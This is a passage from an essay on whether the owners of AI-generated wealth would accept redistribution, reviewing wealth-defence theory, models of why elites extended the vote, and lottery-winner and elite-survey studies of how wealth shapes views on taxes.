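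| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $2 billion | +$1.95 billion |

A person needs a fortune of $25 billion to break even on fighting a tax alone. Twenty-five people with $1 billion each would have to share the cost to break even, and each would be tempted to let the others pay. Someone with $100 billion could profitably fight the tax alone. As fortunes grow, more people can do so.

This holds only if fortunes grow faster than the cost of campaigning. If a boom raised advertising prices and lawyers' fees as much as fortunes, fighting would be no better value than before. Campaigns also tend to cost more when more is at stake, as the $378 million campaign in California in 2026 suggests. But the largest fortunes have been growing faster than the rest of the economy. Winters told Democracy Now! in May 2026 that the average member of the Forbes 400, a list of the richest Americans, has 140,000 times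 the wealth of the median American.

Legal advice is priced similarly. Winters reported that the richest Americans paid $300,000 to $3 million for a "tax opinion" letter, in which lawyers justify not paying some tax. At the 35 percent top rate of the time, a person earning $500,000 owed at most $175,000, so even the cheapest letter would have cost more than it could save. For someone with $50 million of income to shelter, even the most expensive letter could save far more than it cost. According to a 2026 Prospect review of Winters's new book, *The Blind Spot*, the favoured device is now the large partnership, a web of private agreements so complex that it has a 99.95 percent chance of surviving a challenge from the tax authorities.

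Winters measures success by the tax the rich actually pay. He put it at about 55 percent of their income in the 1970s, and at 16.5 percent for the 400 highest earners in 2007. Part of this drop came from Congress cutting the tax on long-term capital gains to 15 percent, though Winters would say that lobbying helped bring about the cut.

Winters's account of motives is weaker than his account of methods. In a review of *Oligarchy* in La Vie des idées, Hägel criticized Winters for assuming, without proof, that the rich act to defend their wealth, and pointed out that the richest citizens of ancient Athens, one of the book's examples, paid heavily for the city's wars. Political scientists disagree about how often the rich get their way. Some find that middle-class voters have kept most of their influence over taxes and spending even as inequality has grown.

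### Wealth as control

A company founder's shares bring votes as well as money. Votes are a positional good in Hirsch's sense, because they always add up to 100 percent. If the company becomes ten times as valuable, the founder is ten times as rich but has no more control over it.

A tax paid in shares can therefore weaken a founder's control of a company, and growth doesn't restore it. Altman's American Equity Fund would levy 2.5 percent a year in new shares. If those shares carried votes, a founder with 51 percent of the company would fall to 49.8 percent after the first year and to about 40 percent after ten. Altman argued that growth would soon make up for the cost, and financially it may. A very profitable company could buy back shares to restore the founder's stake, but this would take cash that the founder may want for expansion.

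Lawmakers could tax founders' shares without weakening their control by taking shares that carry no votes. Public companies can already separate ownership from voting power. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, owns roughly an eighth of Meta but holds more than half of the votes. Offering founders a tax payable in non-voting shares would help show whether they are defending their wealth or their control. Those who mainly fear losing control should accept it far more readily than a tax that reduces their votes.

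Some of the rich also want power beyond their companies. Mowshowitz expected that if a small group controlled very powerful AI, most such groups would redistribute something but let inequality become almost total, and "they would want to retain control". In his scenario, a group could provide a generous basic income and still fight to keep its power. He quoted the investor Paul Graham, who used to be able to say that technology billionaires only wanted to refine their gadgets. Graham still thought this was true of most of them, but no longer of all, because he had seen some use their money for political power.

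### Rich people who ask for higher taxes

Many rich people give away large sums, and some campaign for higher taxes on themselves. Warren Buffett, the investor who built Berkshire Hathaway, has given away more than half of his shares in the company and has said that the government should tax people like him more. His behavior is hard to explain if every rich person defends their rank.

Rueda (2014) argued from European survey data for 2002 to 2010 that altruism is a luxury good that matters most among the rich, and that it is strongest when recipients resemble those who pay. This supports the optimists within a fairly uniform country, but gives less hope to people in poor countries if most of the owners of AI live in California. Gallice and Grillo noted that economists have also attributed elite support for high redistribution to a sense of reciprocity or solidarity.

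Giving is also a poor guide to how someone will respond to a tax. A donor chooses the cause, often gets public credit, and may gain standing, while a taxpayer gets none of this. Donors can also keep most of their control over a company when they give away its shares. Buffett converts his Berkshire shares into a different class before donating them, and the charities receive only 15 percent of the votes that the original shares carried. Whatever his reasons, he gives up control of the company more slowly than he gives up his fortune.

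The larger problem for the optimists is that the generous rich can't stop other rich people from fighting the tax. In the table above, one person with $100 billion can profitably pay for a whole campaign against it, even if every other billionaire is happy to be taxed. A rich supporter could pay for a campaign on the other side, and Winters told Ocampo in an interview for Inequality.org that wealth can be used to undermine the concentration of wealth. But the opponent gets the money back if the campaign succeeds, while a successful supporter pays for the campaign and then pays the tax.

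## The case that the rich concede only under threat or in exchange

Elites have sometimes given up power they would rather have kept. In 1832, 1867 and 1884 a largely wealthy British Parliament extended the vote to more and poorer men, although its members could guess that the new voters might tax them. Lord Elcho, who fought the reforms of the 1860s, said that democracy meant "enabling the poor to tax the rich". A concession here means a lasting transfer of money or political power that an elite agrees to or stops fighting. Such concessions are puzzling if the rich defend their wealth as keenly as Winters believes. Some economists and political scientists explain them by the elite's fear of revolt, and others by what the elite got in return, so neither group needs to assume that the rich became more generous.

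### When a revolt pays

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) quote Elcho to support their view that European elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. They start by asking whether the poor would gain from a revolt, a question they put most simply in their 2006 book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*.

Imagine a country of 100 people, 10 of them rich. The rich receive a share θ (theta) of the country's income *Y*, and the other 90 people divide the rest equally. If the 90 revolt, they win and take everything, but the turmoil permanently destroys a share μ (mu) of the economy. Each poor person then compares two incomes:

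Without a revolt: (1 − θ) × *Y* / 90

After a revolt: (1 − μ) × *Y* / 90

Total income and the number of poor people appear in both lines, so they cancel out. The poor gain from a revolt if the share of the economy that the rich take (θ) is larger than the share a revolt would destroy (μ).

In the table, the country starts with an income of $9 million.

| Case | Total income | Rich people's share (θ) | Share destroyed (μ) | Poor person's income without a revolt | Poor person's income after a revolt | Does a revolt pay? |
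|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $9 million | 0.6 | 0.5 | $40,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| Every income rises tenfold | $90 million | 0.6 | 0.5 | $400,000 | $500,000 | Yes |
| Revolt destroys more | $9 million | 0.6 | 0.9 | $40,000 | $10,000 | No |
| Revolt destroys more, and every income rises tenfold | $90 million | 0.6 | 0.9 | $400,000 | $100,000 | No |
| Revolt destroys more, and only the rich gain from growth | $45 million | 0.92 | 0.9 | $40,000 | $50,000 | Yes |

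Growth that leaves everyone's share of income unchanged doesn't affect whether the poor would gain from a revolt. Growth that goes only to the rich makes a revolt more attractive. If a revolt would destroy 90 percent of the economy, total income has to more than quadruple in this way before the poor would gain from one, but after that the elite faces a threat it didn't face when it was poorer.

In a 2000 paper, Acemoglu and Robinson reached the same result with a fuller model in which people invest and their incomes grow. If only the rich can afford to invest, inequality rises until the elite has to make a lasting concession. If rich and poor grow richer at the same rate, the pressure stays the same. They suggested South Korea and Taiwan as examples. Both governments redistributed land around 1950, when they feared communism, and decades of fairly equal growth followed before either country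 became a democracy.

The poor in this model don't fear being killed in a revolt. Someone who lives on $40,000 a year might risk their life to get $50,000, but it's harder to imagine someone on $400,000 doing so to get $500,000. The book includes a cost of taking part in a revolt but assumes that it rises in line with average income. If the fear of death grows faster than average income, greater wealth could make the poor too comfortable to rebel. The elite would then have less reason to share, even though sharing had become cheaper.

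Organising is another obstacle to revolt. Everyone benefits from a successful revolt, including people who stayed at home, so each person would rather let others fight. The book describes how the Viet Minh, the communist-led movement in Vietnam, dealt with this by giving land to peasants who cooperated. Acemoglu and Robinson then mostly set the problem aside and let a higher μ stand for both the damage and the difficulty of organising. Apolte (2010), in *Why is there no Revolution in North‐Korea?*, objected that they infer what a group will do from what would benefit it, which he called misleading. The objection is serious because a very unequal country can stay quiet for generations if its people can't organise. The threat therefore also depends on technology, including any help AI gives soldiers, police and protesters.

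### Why the poor don't trust a temporary tax

Since the elite would lose everything in a revolt, it will try to buy off the poor. In the starting case, a tax could do this easily. Under the earlier formula for a voter's preferred tax rate, a poor person earning $40,000 in a country with an average income of $90,000 wants a rate of 56 percent. Counting the payment they receive and the waste from the tax, they would have about $53,900 a year, more than the $50,000 they could get from a revolt.

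But the tax has to last. People can organise for a while after a lost war or in a deep recession, but once they go back to work, the elite sets the tax rate again, and it prefers a rate of zero. The poor can foresee this, so they compare a revolt, which would enrich them permanently, with a payment that may stop next year.

Suppose that a serious threat arises in any given year with probability *q*, and that people value next year's income at a fraction *β* (beta) of this year's. If the elite pays only in threatening years, the poor person's prospects at the moment of threat are worth the same as a steady yearly income of:

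$40,000 + [1 − *β* × (1 − *q*)] × $13,900

The $13,900 is the yearly gain from the tax. The next table uses a *β* of 0.95.

| What the elite offers | Equivalent steady income of a poor person | Is it better than a revolt ($50,000)? |
|---|---|---|
| Tax in threatening years only, with a threat one year in ten | $42,000 | No |
| Tax in threatening years only, with a threat nine years in ten | $52,600 | Yes |
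| The vote, so that the poor set the tax every year | $53,900 | Yes |

When threats of revolt are rare, no temporary payment is big enough to prevent one, and the elite can prevent it only by giving the poor the power to set taxes. The book compares this to a customer giving a shopkeeper a postdated cheque. The shopkeeper decides when to cash it, so he doesn't have to trust the customer to pay later. An ordinary contract would not work, because the elite controls the courts that would have to enforce it.

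The table also shows that, surprisingly, the elite in the 2000 paper's model does not extend the vote if the poor threaten it often enough. If threats come nearly every year, the poor can believe the elite's promises to redistribute because the elite will have to keep paying, so it never has to share power. In the example, this happens once threats come in about seven years out of ten. Acemoglu and Robinson used this result to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe in the late nineteenth century, built a welfare state under Bismarck while an aristocratic elite kept control of the government. Britain and France had weaker labour movements and extended the vote.

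Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) issued a correction to the paper's mathematics. According to *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2020), it concerned the first proposition, which sets out when elites extend the vote and when they pay. Acemoglu (2024) presents a later version of the model in his lecture slides, *Political Economy of Institutions and Development*. In this version, people who expect to get the vote soon may tolerate a short delay, which tempts the elite to put it off. For some values of μ, the elite therefore sometimes extends the vote and sometimes gambles on delay, and revolutions occasionally happen. The effect of frequent threats still holds. Acemoglu also lets the elite care about its reputation, since the poor could punish a broken promise by revolting at the next opportunity. This makes promises of larger payments credible, but only up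 to a limit.

### Repression is often cheaper

Elites can also send in the army. In the model in Acemoglu's lectures, repression always works, but everyone loses part of that year's income. In the example, democracy would cut a rich person's income from $540,000 to about $276,000 every year. Suppose repression costs the rich person a full year's income. If threats come one year in ten, this is equivalent to losing only about $78,000 a year, so the elite will choose repression.

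Because threats are rare, temporary payments are worthless to the poor, but the elite also seldom has to pay for soldiers. The model produces democracy only if repression does more damage than in this example, for instance by ruining the economy for several years. In reality, elites also have to worry that the army will change sides.

Inequality also makes repression more attractive to the rich, because they have more to lose from being outvoted. Acemoglu concluded that democracy emerges only at intermediate levels of inequality. If a country is very equal, the poor have little reason to revolt, and if it is very unequal, the elite would rather fight than accept democracy. An economic boom that enriched only the elite could push a country from intermediate to high inequality.

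### Did fear extend the vote?

Acemoglu and Robinson relied mainly on the timing of reforms. The Swing Riots of 1830, in which farm workers smashed threshing machines, came shortly before the British reform of 1832. During the 1850s Lord John Russell tried several times to extend the vote further, but the House of Commons saw no need and refused. A sharp recession followed, and in July 1866 riots broke out in London's Hyde Park. The following year Parliament nearly doubled the electorate, from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Sweden's conservatives gave way in November 1918, after revolutions in Russia and Germany and mass protests at home. Persuasion by Enlightenment ideas would not easily explain why elites in Sweden and Germany shared power so much later than those in Britain and France.

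Many of these threats followed wars and depressions, as did some large increases in top tax rates. The theory also fits the Great Depression, the major exception to Friedman's pattern.

The evidence about motives is weaker. Acemoglu and Robinson quoted Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform, as saying, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Osborne's *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* (2024) argued that they had misread Grey's statements and pointed out errors in how they presented the evidence. Even an accurate quotation would prove little, because a politician who wants reform has reason to exaggerate the danger of refusing it. The historian Joseph Hamburger argued that the threat of revolution was a bluff by the Radicals, the movement's most committed reformers. If a concession does prevent a revolt, it is hard to show afterward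 that the revolt would have happened.

Some threats brought no reform. The Chartists, a British working-class movement that demanded votes for all men, held huge demonstrations at the height of their power in April 1848, when revolutions were breaking out across Europe. Prince Albert wrote, "We had our revolution yesterday, and it ended in smoke," and Parliament passed no major extension of the vote for another 19 years. This fits the theory if the Chartists could not have won, since the elite then had no need to concede. But if historians can judge how serious a threat was only by whether the elite gave way, no evidence could disprove the theory.

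There were also reforms without much visible threat. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledged in their book that white men in the United States and citizens of Costa Rica won the vote with relatively little conflict. They thought that changing social values did more than fear to win the vote for British women. Suffragettes bombed railway stations, but they posed no serious danger of revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson argued that this was because votes for women had little effect on redistribution between rich and poor. This suggests that elites yield to changing values when doing so costs them little money, which helps to reconcile the evidence with the idea that elites can be generous.

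Elites may also lose power without choosing to. Treisman (2020) argued in *Democracy by mistake* that autocrats' errors trigger moves to freer government, using Greece in 1974 as an example. The Greek military government fell that year after it backed a coup in Cyprus and provoked a Turkish invasion. Models in which a calculating elite gives up only as much as it must to survive do not describe this well.

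Statistical tests are less vulnerable to selective quotation. Acemoglu's lectures discuss one by Aidt and Jensen (2012), who compared the share of adults who could vote in European countries with the threat of revolution at the time. Because reform might also affect unrest, they used events in neighbouring countries to isolate the effect of the threat. Acemoglu concluded that some of the evidence fits the theory but that "much remains to be done".

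### How much money the vote moved

Even if the rich extended the vote out of fear, the new voters still had to use it to win redistribution. Acemoglu and Robinson noted that British taxes rose from 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, though the First World War accounts for some of that increase. School enrollment among ten-year-olds also rose after the 1867 reform, from 40 percent in 1870 to practically 100 percent by 1900.

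Much less redistribution took place in the first half-century or so of reform. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, found that British government spending, excluding wars, was no larger a share of national income in 1890 than in 1790. Spending on poor relief fell from 2 percent of national income in 1820 to less than 1 percent for most of the rest of the century. They granted that legal strikes and recognised trade unions probably raised wages, which the public accounts don't show.

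According to Acemoglu's lectures, research on many countries that he and three colleagues published in 2013 found that democracies collect more tax than other governments but have little or no effect on inequality. Among the possible reasons he listed is that the middle class directs much of the spending to itself.

Another of his explanations is closer to Winters's idea of wealth defence. In a model that Acemoglu and Robinson published in 2008, a small landowning elite can spend money on influence, such as lobbying. Each member keeps spending until another dollar would bring back only a dollar. When citizens gain the vote, the elite raises its spending just enough to offset their new power, and gets its way as often as before. This result depends on money buying as much influence in a democracy as in a dictatorship. If democracy limits what money can buy, citizens do better. Limits on political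 spending may therefore determine whether a transfer of power also redistributes any money.

### Sewers in exchange for votes

Lizzeri and Persico suggested instead that peaceful reform happens because most of the elite wants it. They thought politicians competing for few voters tend to buy them off individually with jobs, contracts and cash, and neglect projects that benefit everyone.

In their example, 100 people have $1,000 each, and only 50 of them, the elite, can vote. The city could spend the whole $100,000 on a sewer worth $3,000 to every resident. One party promises the sewer. The other promises to take everyone's money and give slightly more than $3,000 each to 33 of the voters. Those 33 are a majority of the 50, so the party that promises cash wins. The other 17 voters and everyone who can't vote get nothing.

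If all 100 people can vote, $100,000 still buys about 33 votes, which is no longer a majority, so the handouts lose and both parties promise the sewer. The 33 voters who used to get handouts are about as well off as before, and the other 17 are $3,000 better off. If members of the elite don't know in advance who would get the handouts, all of them prefer to let everyone vote.

In the full model, the elite is usually divided. Elite voters who are easily swayed by handouts want to keep the vote narrow, while the rest gain from extending it. The outcome depends on how valuable public projects are, and when these projects are worth little, the whole elite opposes reform. A general rise in wealth therefore encourages reform only if it also makes public goods more valuable. It may even discourage reform, because it gives politicians more money for handouts, and recipients in the elite have less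 reason to complain.

Lizzeri and Persico argued that industrial growth in Britain raised the value of public goods by crowding people into cities. Life expectancy in the large provincial cities was 29 years in the 1830s, more than ten years below the national figure. Cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831 and 1832, and it spread from poor districts to rich ones. Local government, which built sewers, water systems and paved roads, grew from 17 percent of public spending in 1790 to 41 percent in 1890.

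They also drew on what reformers said. In an 1822 speech, Lord John Russell counted how members of Parliament had voted on spending he considered wasteful. Among members from boroughs with fewer than 500 inhabitants, 1 in 20 had opposed it, compared with 66 of 113 from boroughs with more than 5,000. Russell was campaigning for reform and had chosen which votes to count, so the figures are better evidence of what reformers hoped to achieve than of corruption.

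The timing of the spending is a problem for this account. Local authorities asked the central government for £11 million in sanitation loans between 1848 and 1870 and for £84 million between 1871 and 1897. Most of the requests came about 40 years or more after the 1832 reform, once the 1867 reform had given many workers the vote. This suggests that pressure from workers mattered more than the elite's wish for better government. Lizzeri and Persico presented their theory as a complement to explanations based on the threat of revolution, and showed that reform could happen without that threat.

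### Schools in exchange for skilled workers

Factory owners can also gain directly from spending on the poor. The economists Oded Galor and Omer Moav argued in *Das Human-Kapital* (2006) that capitalists supported public schooling because their machines were worth more with educated workers to run them. An owner who paid to educate workers could lose them to a competitor, so owners had reason to support a tax that all of them would pay. In their account, contrary to Marx's prediction, owners helped to end the class conflict by giving workers valuable skills they could sell.

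Suppose that a school tax costs an owner $1 million a year and that the literate workers it helps produce add $1.5 million to the owner's profits. The owner gains $500,000 a year, and so has reason to support the tax even without sympathy for the children. The same is true if the tax and the added profits both grow tenfold. But if new machines make literate workers unnecessary, the added profits disappear, and the owner would rather not pay the tax, even if far richer than before.

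Unlike Acemoglu and Robinson's model, this theory predicts that a growing stock of machinery leads to more sharing, because each machine makes skilled workers more valuable. The prediction holds only for machines that need people, so wealth from oil, or from AI that replaced skilled workers, would not have this effect.

Galor and Moav's evidence came from votes in the House of Commons on the 1902 Education Act, which expanded secondary schooling. Members from areas where industry relied more on skilled workers were more likely to support it. But many working men in those areas could vote by then, and they may have wanted schools for their own children. The Education Act of 1870, the first big national step, is just as hard to interpret because it came when industry was demanding more skills and three years after Parliament had given many urban workers the vote. Lizzeri and Persico thought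 that demand for an educated workforce might have led part of the elite to support a wider vote, in which case the two explanations overlap.

### A new elite seeks protection from the old one

The political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels doubted that the poor were the main actors. In *Inequality and Democratization* (2014), they argued that newly rich people such as merchants and manufacturers push for democracy because they fear the government. They own a growing share of the economy but have no say over the state, which can tax or seize what they have built. An elected parliament protects them. A related idea, which Lizzeri and Persico credit to Fleck and Hanssen, is that farmers in ancient Greece invested too little in land that a ruler might take, and that democracy let the ruler promise not to take it. The ruler gains from the exchange because the country becomes more productive.

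In a poor farming country, almost everyone outside the ruling class is equally poor. When a new commercial class appears, income inequality rises, and so does the number of people with property to protect. Ansell and Samuels therefore expected democracy to be more likely when income inequality was rising, and less likely when a few landlords owned most of the land. They reported both patterns in data covering many countries and going back to the nineteenth century, though the figures for the earliest decades are rough. The finding about land is the better test of their argument, because a theory based on angry workers would also predict that democracy is more likely when income inequality is rising.

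The theory predicts no reform if a boom makes the old elite and the newcomers richer in the same proportion, because the balance of power between them doesn't change. It predicts reform when the new fortunes belong to people outside the government. But the people who gain power this way want to limit what the state can take from them, so the poor may get nothing. In Britain the 1832 reform gave the vote mainly to the middle class. Two years later Parliament gave wealthier property owners up to six votes each in local decisions about poor relief, and spending on the poor fell.

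## What getting richer does to people's views on redistribution

If abundance makes people willing to share, someone who becomes rich should object to redistribution less than before. In surveys across many countries, rich people want less redistribution than poor people, but the rich may have held those views before they got rich. Researchers have therefore looked for people who became richer by chance.

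### Lottery winners

A lottery comes close to a controlled experiment because only luck separates the winners from others who bought the same tickets, so a lasting difference in their views should come from the money. *Pocketbook Politics* (Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues, 2024) studied 3,362 Swedish lottery players whose prizes totaled $277 million. It compared people who had won larger and smaller prizes on the same kind of scratch card in the same year. It also compared big winners in a subscription lottery with non-winners of the same sex and age who had bought the same number of tickets. Sweden's statistics agency sent out the survey in 2016, between 5 and 22 years after the draws, with a letter that didn't mention lotteries.

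Winners were more opposed to the capital taxes they might have to pay, those on wealth, inheritances and property. Sweden abolished these taxes between 2005 and 2008 but has continued to debate them. For each $100,000 won, opposition to capital taxes rose by 0.044 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers differ). Views on redistribution in general, measured by questions such as whether to reduce inequality, moved by only 0.001 standard deviations.

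The size of the possible tax bills supports this reading. A $100,000 prize raised a winner's recorded wealth by about $53,500 on average, which could have cost them up to $803 a year under the old wealth tax. The extra tax on income from that wealth came to only about $343, and winners' views on the capital income tax didn't change. Brännlund and colleagues also suggested that people notice a yearly bill more than a tax withheld from their pay, and that they mind losing what they already own more than giving up part of their future income.

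Winners' opposition to capital taxes also faded as the money ran out. An earlier draft of the study, *The Causal Effects of Wealth on Political Participation and Political Preferences* (2023), estimated that only about a fifth of a prize still showed up in the official wealth register after ten years. If winners had answered the survey in the year they won, the effect might have been about 0.116 standard deviations per $100,000, nearly three times the measured effect. A separate calculation, assuming that winners use up 5 percent of the prize each year, gave 0.113. Both figures are crude, but they are consistent with people opposing capital taxes in proportion to the wealth they have left.

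Even the larger figure is modest. The average supporters of left-wing and right-wing parties were 0.99 standard deviations apart in their views on capital taxes, so it would take a prize of about $880,000 to move the average left-wing supporter to the average right-wing view. Winners and their children were also no more likely to vote or run for office.

Doherty, Gerber and Green (2006) studied American lottery winners, whose prizes were much bigger. For *Personal Income and Attitudes Toward Redistribution*, they interviewed 342 people who had won between $48,000 and $15.1 million in an eastern state's lottery. People who had won more were more hostile to the estate tax, the US tax on large inheritances, and marginally more hostile to government redistribution. Their broader views on inequality and social insurance hardly differed. A post on Econlib, an economics site, treated the weak general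 effects as support for the view that people don't vote in their own interest, while the Swedish researchers concluded that on capital taxes they do. The two conclusions are compatible if self-interest matters mainly when people can foresee what a policy will cost them.

The American prizes also allow a rough test of whether opposition levels off as people get richer. In the 2023 draft, Brännlund and colleagues estimated from the published figures that each $100,000 won on an individual ticket made a winner 0.3 percentage points more likely to want the estate tax abolished. For people who had shared a ticket, and so had usually won less, the estimate was 2.3 points, though very uncertain. The difference suggests that opposition rises more slowly as people get richer, but the optimists' claim requires it to fall.

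A British study found a larger political effect from much smaller prizes. Powdthavee and Oswald (2014), in *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?*, used a survey that questioned the same people every year. Among people who hadn't favoured the Conservatives the year before, 13 percent of those without a lottery win switched to them, compared with nearly 18 percent of those who had won £500 or more. When the study compared each person's views across years, a win of that size moved support about 0.13 points towards the Conservatives on a seven-point scale from strongly Labour to strongly Conservative. The shift came mainly from men. The survey didn't record how many tickets people bought, so winners may have differed from non-winners to begin with, but comparing people with themselves removes most of that problem.

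But the British study had only 541 wins of £500 or more. Brännlund and colleagues put the average win at about £2,700, and calculated that the British result implied an effect per dollar nearly 70 times as large as the one they had found in Sweden. They concluded that the sample was too small to detect effects of the size they had found. In a sample that small, an effect usually looks significant only if chance has exaggerated it. Erik Peterson's study of American winners, which they also reviewed, found at most a slight move toward registering as a Republican.

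| Study | Winners | Prizes | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brännlund and colleagues, Sweden | 3,362 people surveyed, including some non-winners | Mostly modest, 2% above $1 million | More opposition to taxes on wealth, inheritance and property, but no change on redistribution in general |
| Doherty and colleagues, United States | 342 people | $48,000 to $15.1 million | More opposition to the estate tax, little change in broader views |
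| Peterson, United States | 1,933 prizes | $10,000 to $1.7 million | Possibly a slight rise in Republican registration |
| Powdthavee and Oswald, Britain | 541 wins of £500 or more | Up to £185,000 | Small shift toward the Conservatives |

Comparing identical twins is another check, because they share their genes and usually their upbringing. In Sweden, when one twin was richer than the other, their policy views differed much less than those of rich and poor people in general. Wealth may have had no effect on their views of several policies. Most of the difference between rich and poor voters' views therefore probably comes from something other than wealth.

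### Getting richer and moving up

Winning a lottery makes people richer and also lifts them above their neighbours. An AI boom might make most people richer without lifting them above their neighbours, so it matters whether people's views on redistribution depend on their absolute or relative wealth.

*Rank vs Income*, by Moene, Barth and Finseraas, tried to separate the effects of rank and income using American and Norwegian data. When people's incomes rose but their rank stayed the same, they wanted less redistribution but more social insurance, which protects people against risks such as illness and unemployment. This is the closest match in the survey evidence to a boom that makes everyone richer. It partly supports the optimists, since social insurance also moves money to people who have lost their jobs. But people want insurance because they might need it, and the owner of an AI company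 has little reason to fear unemployment.

Brunner, Ross and Washington (2011) studied how California neighbourhoods voted on ballot propositions as changes in the wider economy raised or lowered the value of their residents' existing skills. Neighbourhoods that gained became less supportive of redistribution, and they voted more conservatively even on issues such as crime and gambling. The researchers had real votes rather than survey answers, but only as neighbourhood totals, so they couldn't tell whether individuals had changed their minds or different people had turned out to vote.

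Both results fit poorly with Friedman's theory that rising living standards make a majority more generous. Poltier, Pontusson and Rosset (2023), in *Income Growth and Inequality as Joint Determinants of Preferences of Redistribution*, likewise started from the hypothesis that strong income growth lowers demand for redistribution among both rich and poor Europeans. But people who want less redistribution don't necessarily care less about the poor. If their neighbours are all doing well, they may think that fewer people need help.

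People's idea of their rank can also change while their income stays the same. Karadja, Möllerström and Seim (2017), in *Richer (and Holier) Than Thou?*, found that most Swedes underestimated their place in the income distribution. The researchers told some of them their true position, and those who learned they were richer than they had thought wanted less redistribution. The change came from people who already leaned to the right, thought that taxes damage the economy and believed that success comes from effort rather than luck. The news seems to have strengthened opinions they already held, which suggests that the response of people who get rich in a boom depends on what they believed beforehand.

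### How the wealthy differ from everyone else

Lottery winners are mostly ordinary people with some extra money. Owners of AI companies have usually spent years building businesses, and they may think differently about redistribution for that reason.

Surveying people like them is difficult and expensive. In 2011 Benjamin Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright interviewed 104 wealthy people in the Chicago area. Their average wealth was $14 million, according to Demos' *Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans*. The sociology site The Society Pages reported that only 17 percent of them thought the government should reduce inequality by redistributing wealth, compared with 53 percent of the public. The views of those with $40 million or more were even further from the public's.

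If wealth softened people's objections to redistribution, the very richest respondents should have been closer to the public. But they were only a fraction of the 104 people surveyed, and Page and Bartels (2013), in *The 1% aren't like the rest of us*, stressed that the sample was small and came from a single metropolitan area. Respondents were also unusually active in politics. Two-thirds had given money, $4,633 on average, according to the researchers' later post on The Society Pages.

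Cohn, Jessen and colleagues (2023), in *Wealthy Americans and redistribution*, reached many more people by defining the wealthy as the top 5 percent by income and wealth, which includes many doctors and managers as well as millionaires. Their experiment (also described in the 2019 draft *Why do the rich oppose redistribution?*) measured ideas of fairness separately from self-interest. Workers did a task for pay, and participants, with none of their own money at stake, could move money from the better-paid worker to the worse-paid one. Wealthy participants moved less than other Americans did. This difference in ideas of fairness accounted for 45 percent of the gap in 2016 presidential voting between the wealthy and everyone else.

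The most useful result for predicting how AI owners will behave is that people who said they had worked their way up were especially accepting of inequality, while people born into wealth had much the same ideas of fairness as the public. According to the University of Michigan School of Information, Cohn said this contradicts the notion that people from humble beginnings will sympathise with more equal incomes.

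Making a fortune may persuade people that they deserved it, or people who already believe fortunes are deserved may be more likely to make one. Lottery winners in Sweden became no more convinced that success comes from hard work, and if anything slightly less, which shows that money alone doesn't have this effect. Most of the people who control the leading AI companies made their own fortunes, so they belong to the group that accepts inequality most readily. Their heirs may hold views closer to the public's, but that could take decades to matter, and even heirs who share the public's ideas of fairness may fight a tax on their inheritance.

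*The Distributional Preferences of an Elite* (Fisman and colleagues, 2015) studied Yale Law School students, who were likely to gain power but didn't have it yet. The students divided money between themselves and a stranger. Giving up a dollar might bring the stranger two dollars in one round and only fifty cents in another. People who care mostly about the total give up more when giving is cheap, while those who care mostly about equality give up more when it is expensive, because otherwise the stranger falls too far behind. The law students were less fair-minded than a broad sample of Americans and much more concerned with the total.

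Abundance might weaken objections to a tax for wasting output, since waste matters less when output is plentiful, as Khosla argued. It seems less likely to sway the wealthy people in Cohn's experiment, because their choices reflected a view of what the two workers deserved, and growth gives them no reason to change that view.

### Technology founders and billionaires

The views of technology founders give the optimists some support. *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2019) surveyed technology entrepreneurs and compared them with other groups, including campaign donors. The entrepreneurs supported redistribution and were liberal on social issues but conservative about regulating business, a combination that is rare among other wealthy people. The researchers thought these views came partly from values typical of people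 who go into technology, so wealth needn't have caused them.

This is the best reason in the survey evidence to expect AI's owners to accept higher taxes, and it fits what Altman and Amodei have said in public. But the survey predates the AI boom, and most founders of technology companies never become billionaires. The taxes on the rich that these founders supported would have cost most of them far less than a wealth tax would cost the owner of a leading AI company today. The evidence from the Swedish winners suggests that people can keep favouring equality while turning against the particular tax that would fall on them.

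Nobody has managed to survey many billionaires. As Page said in an interview, *A Welcome New Twist on America's Tax Future*, "you can't just knock on Bill Gates's door". For *Billionaires and Stealth Politics* (2018), he, Seawright and Matthew Lacombe instead used software to collect everything the 100 richest American billionaires had said or done in public about politics. Over ten years, almost none of the 100 had said anything in public about Social Security, the state pension, although many had given large sums to politicians, more of them conservative than liberal. The researchers called this "stealth politics", because the donors were helping to promote policies that most voters disliked without having to defend them.

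Public statements are a poor guide to what the very rich want, because most of them say little about tax. A billionaire who favours higher taxes can make a good impression by saying so, while one who opposes them can quietly give money to candidates. The few who call for higher taxes are therefore probably more generous than the rest. But silence and donations don't prove opposition, since many people avoid talking about politics and a donor may like a candidate for reasons unrelated to tax.

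### Evidence that the rich are no more selfish

The clearest evidence for the optimists comes from an experiment with misdirected post. In *Are the Rich More Selfish than the Poor?*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2017) delivered envelopes to rich and poor households in a Dutch city as if the postman had made a mistake. Households could see that some envelopes held cash, which anybody could spend, and others held a payment only the addressee could use. Comparing the two showed how much of people's behaviour came from the temptation of the money and how much from the trouble of sending the envelope on.

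Rich households returned more envelopes than poor ones, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the pressures of poverty and for a banknote being worth more to a poor family. Rich and poor seemed to care about other people equally, but the rich could better afford to act on it.

This is an example of diminishing marginal utility, and it supports the part of the optimists' case that relies on slight benevolence. But the sums were tiny for the rich households, and the money clearly belonged to somebody else, whereas most people who pay tax on a fortune believe the money is theirs. Cohn's experiment suggests that the self-made wealthy believe this more firmly than others.

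Another finding in the optimists' favour comes from American survey data from 1978 to 2010. The rich wanted less redistribution than the poor, but their support rose more than the poor's as inequality increased. That could reflect altruism, or fear of how an unequal society affects the rich themselves. If AI makes incomes much more unequal, this pattern suggests the rich would resist redistribution somewhat less, although inequality changed far more slowly in that period than it might in an AI boom.

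### How much the rich say they need

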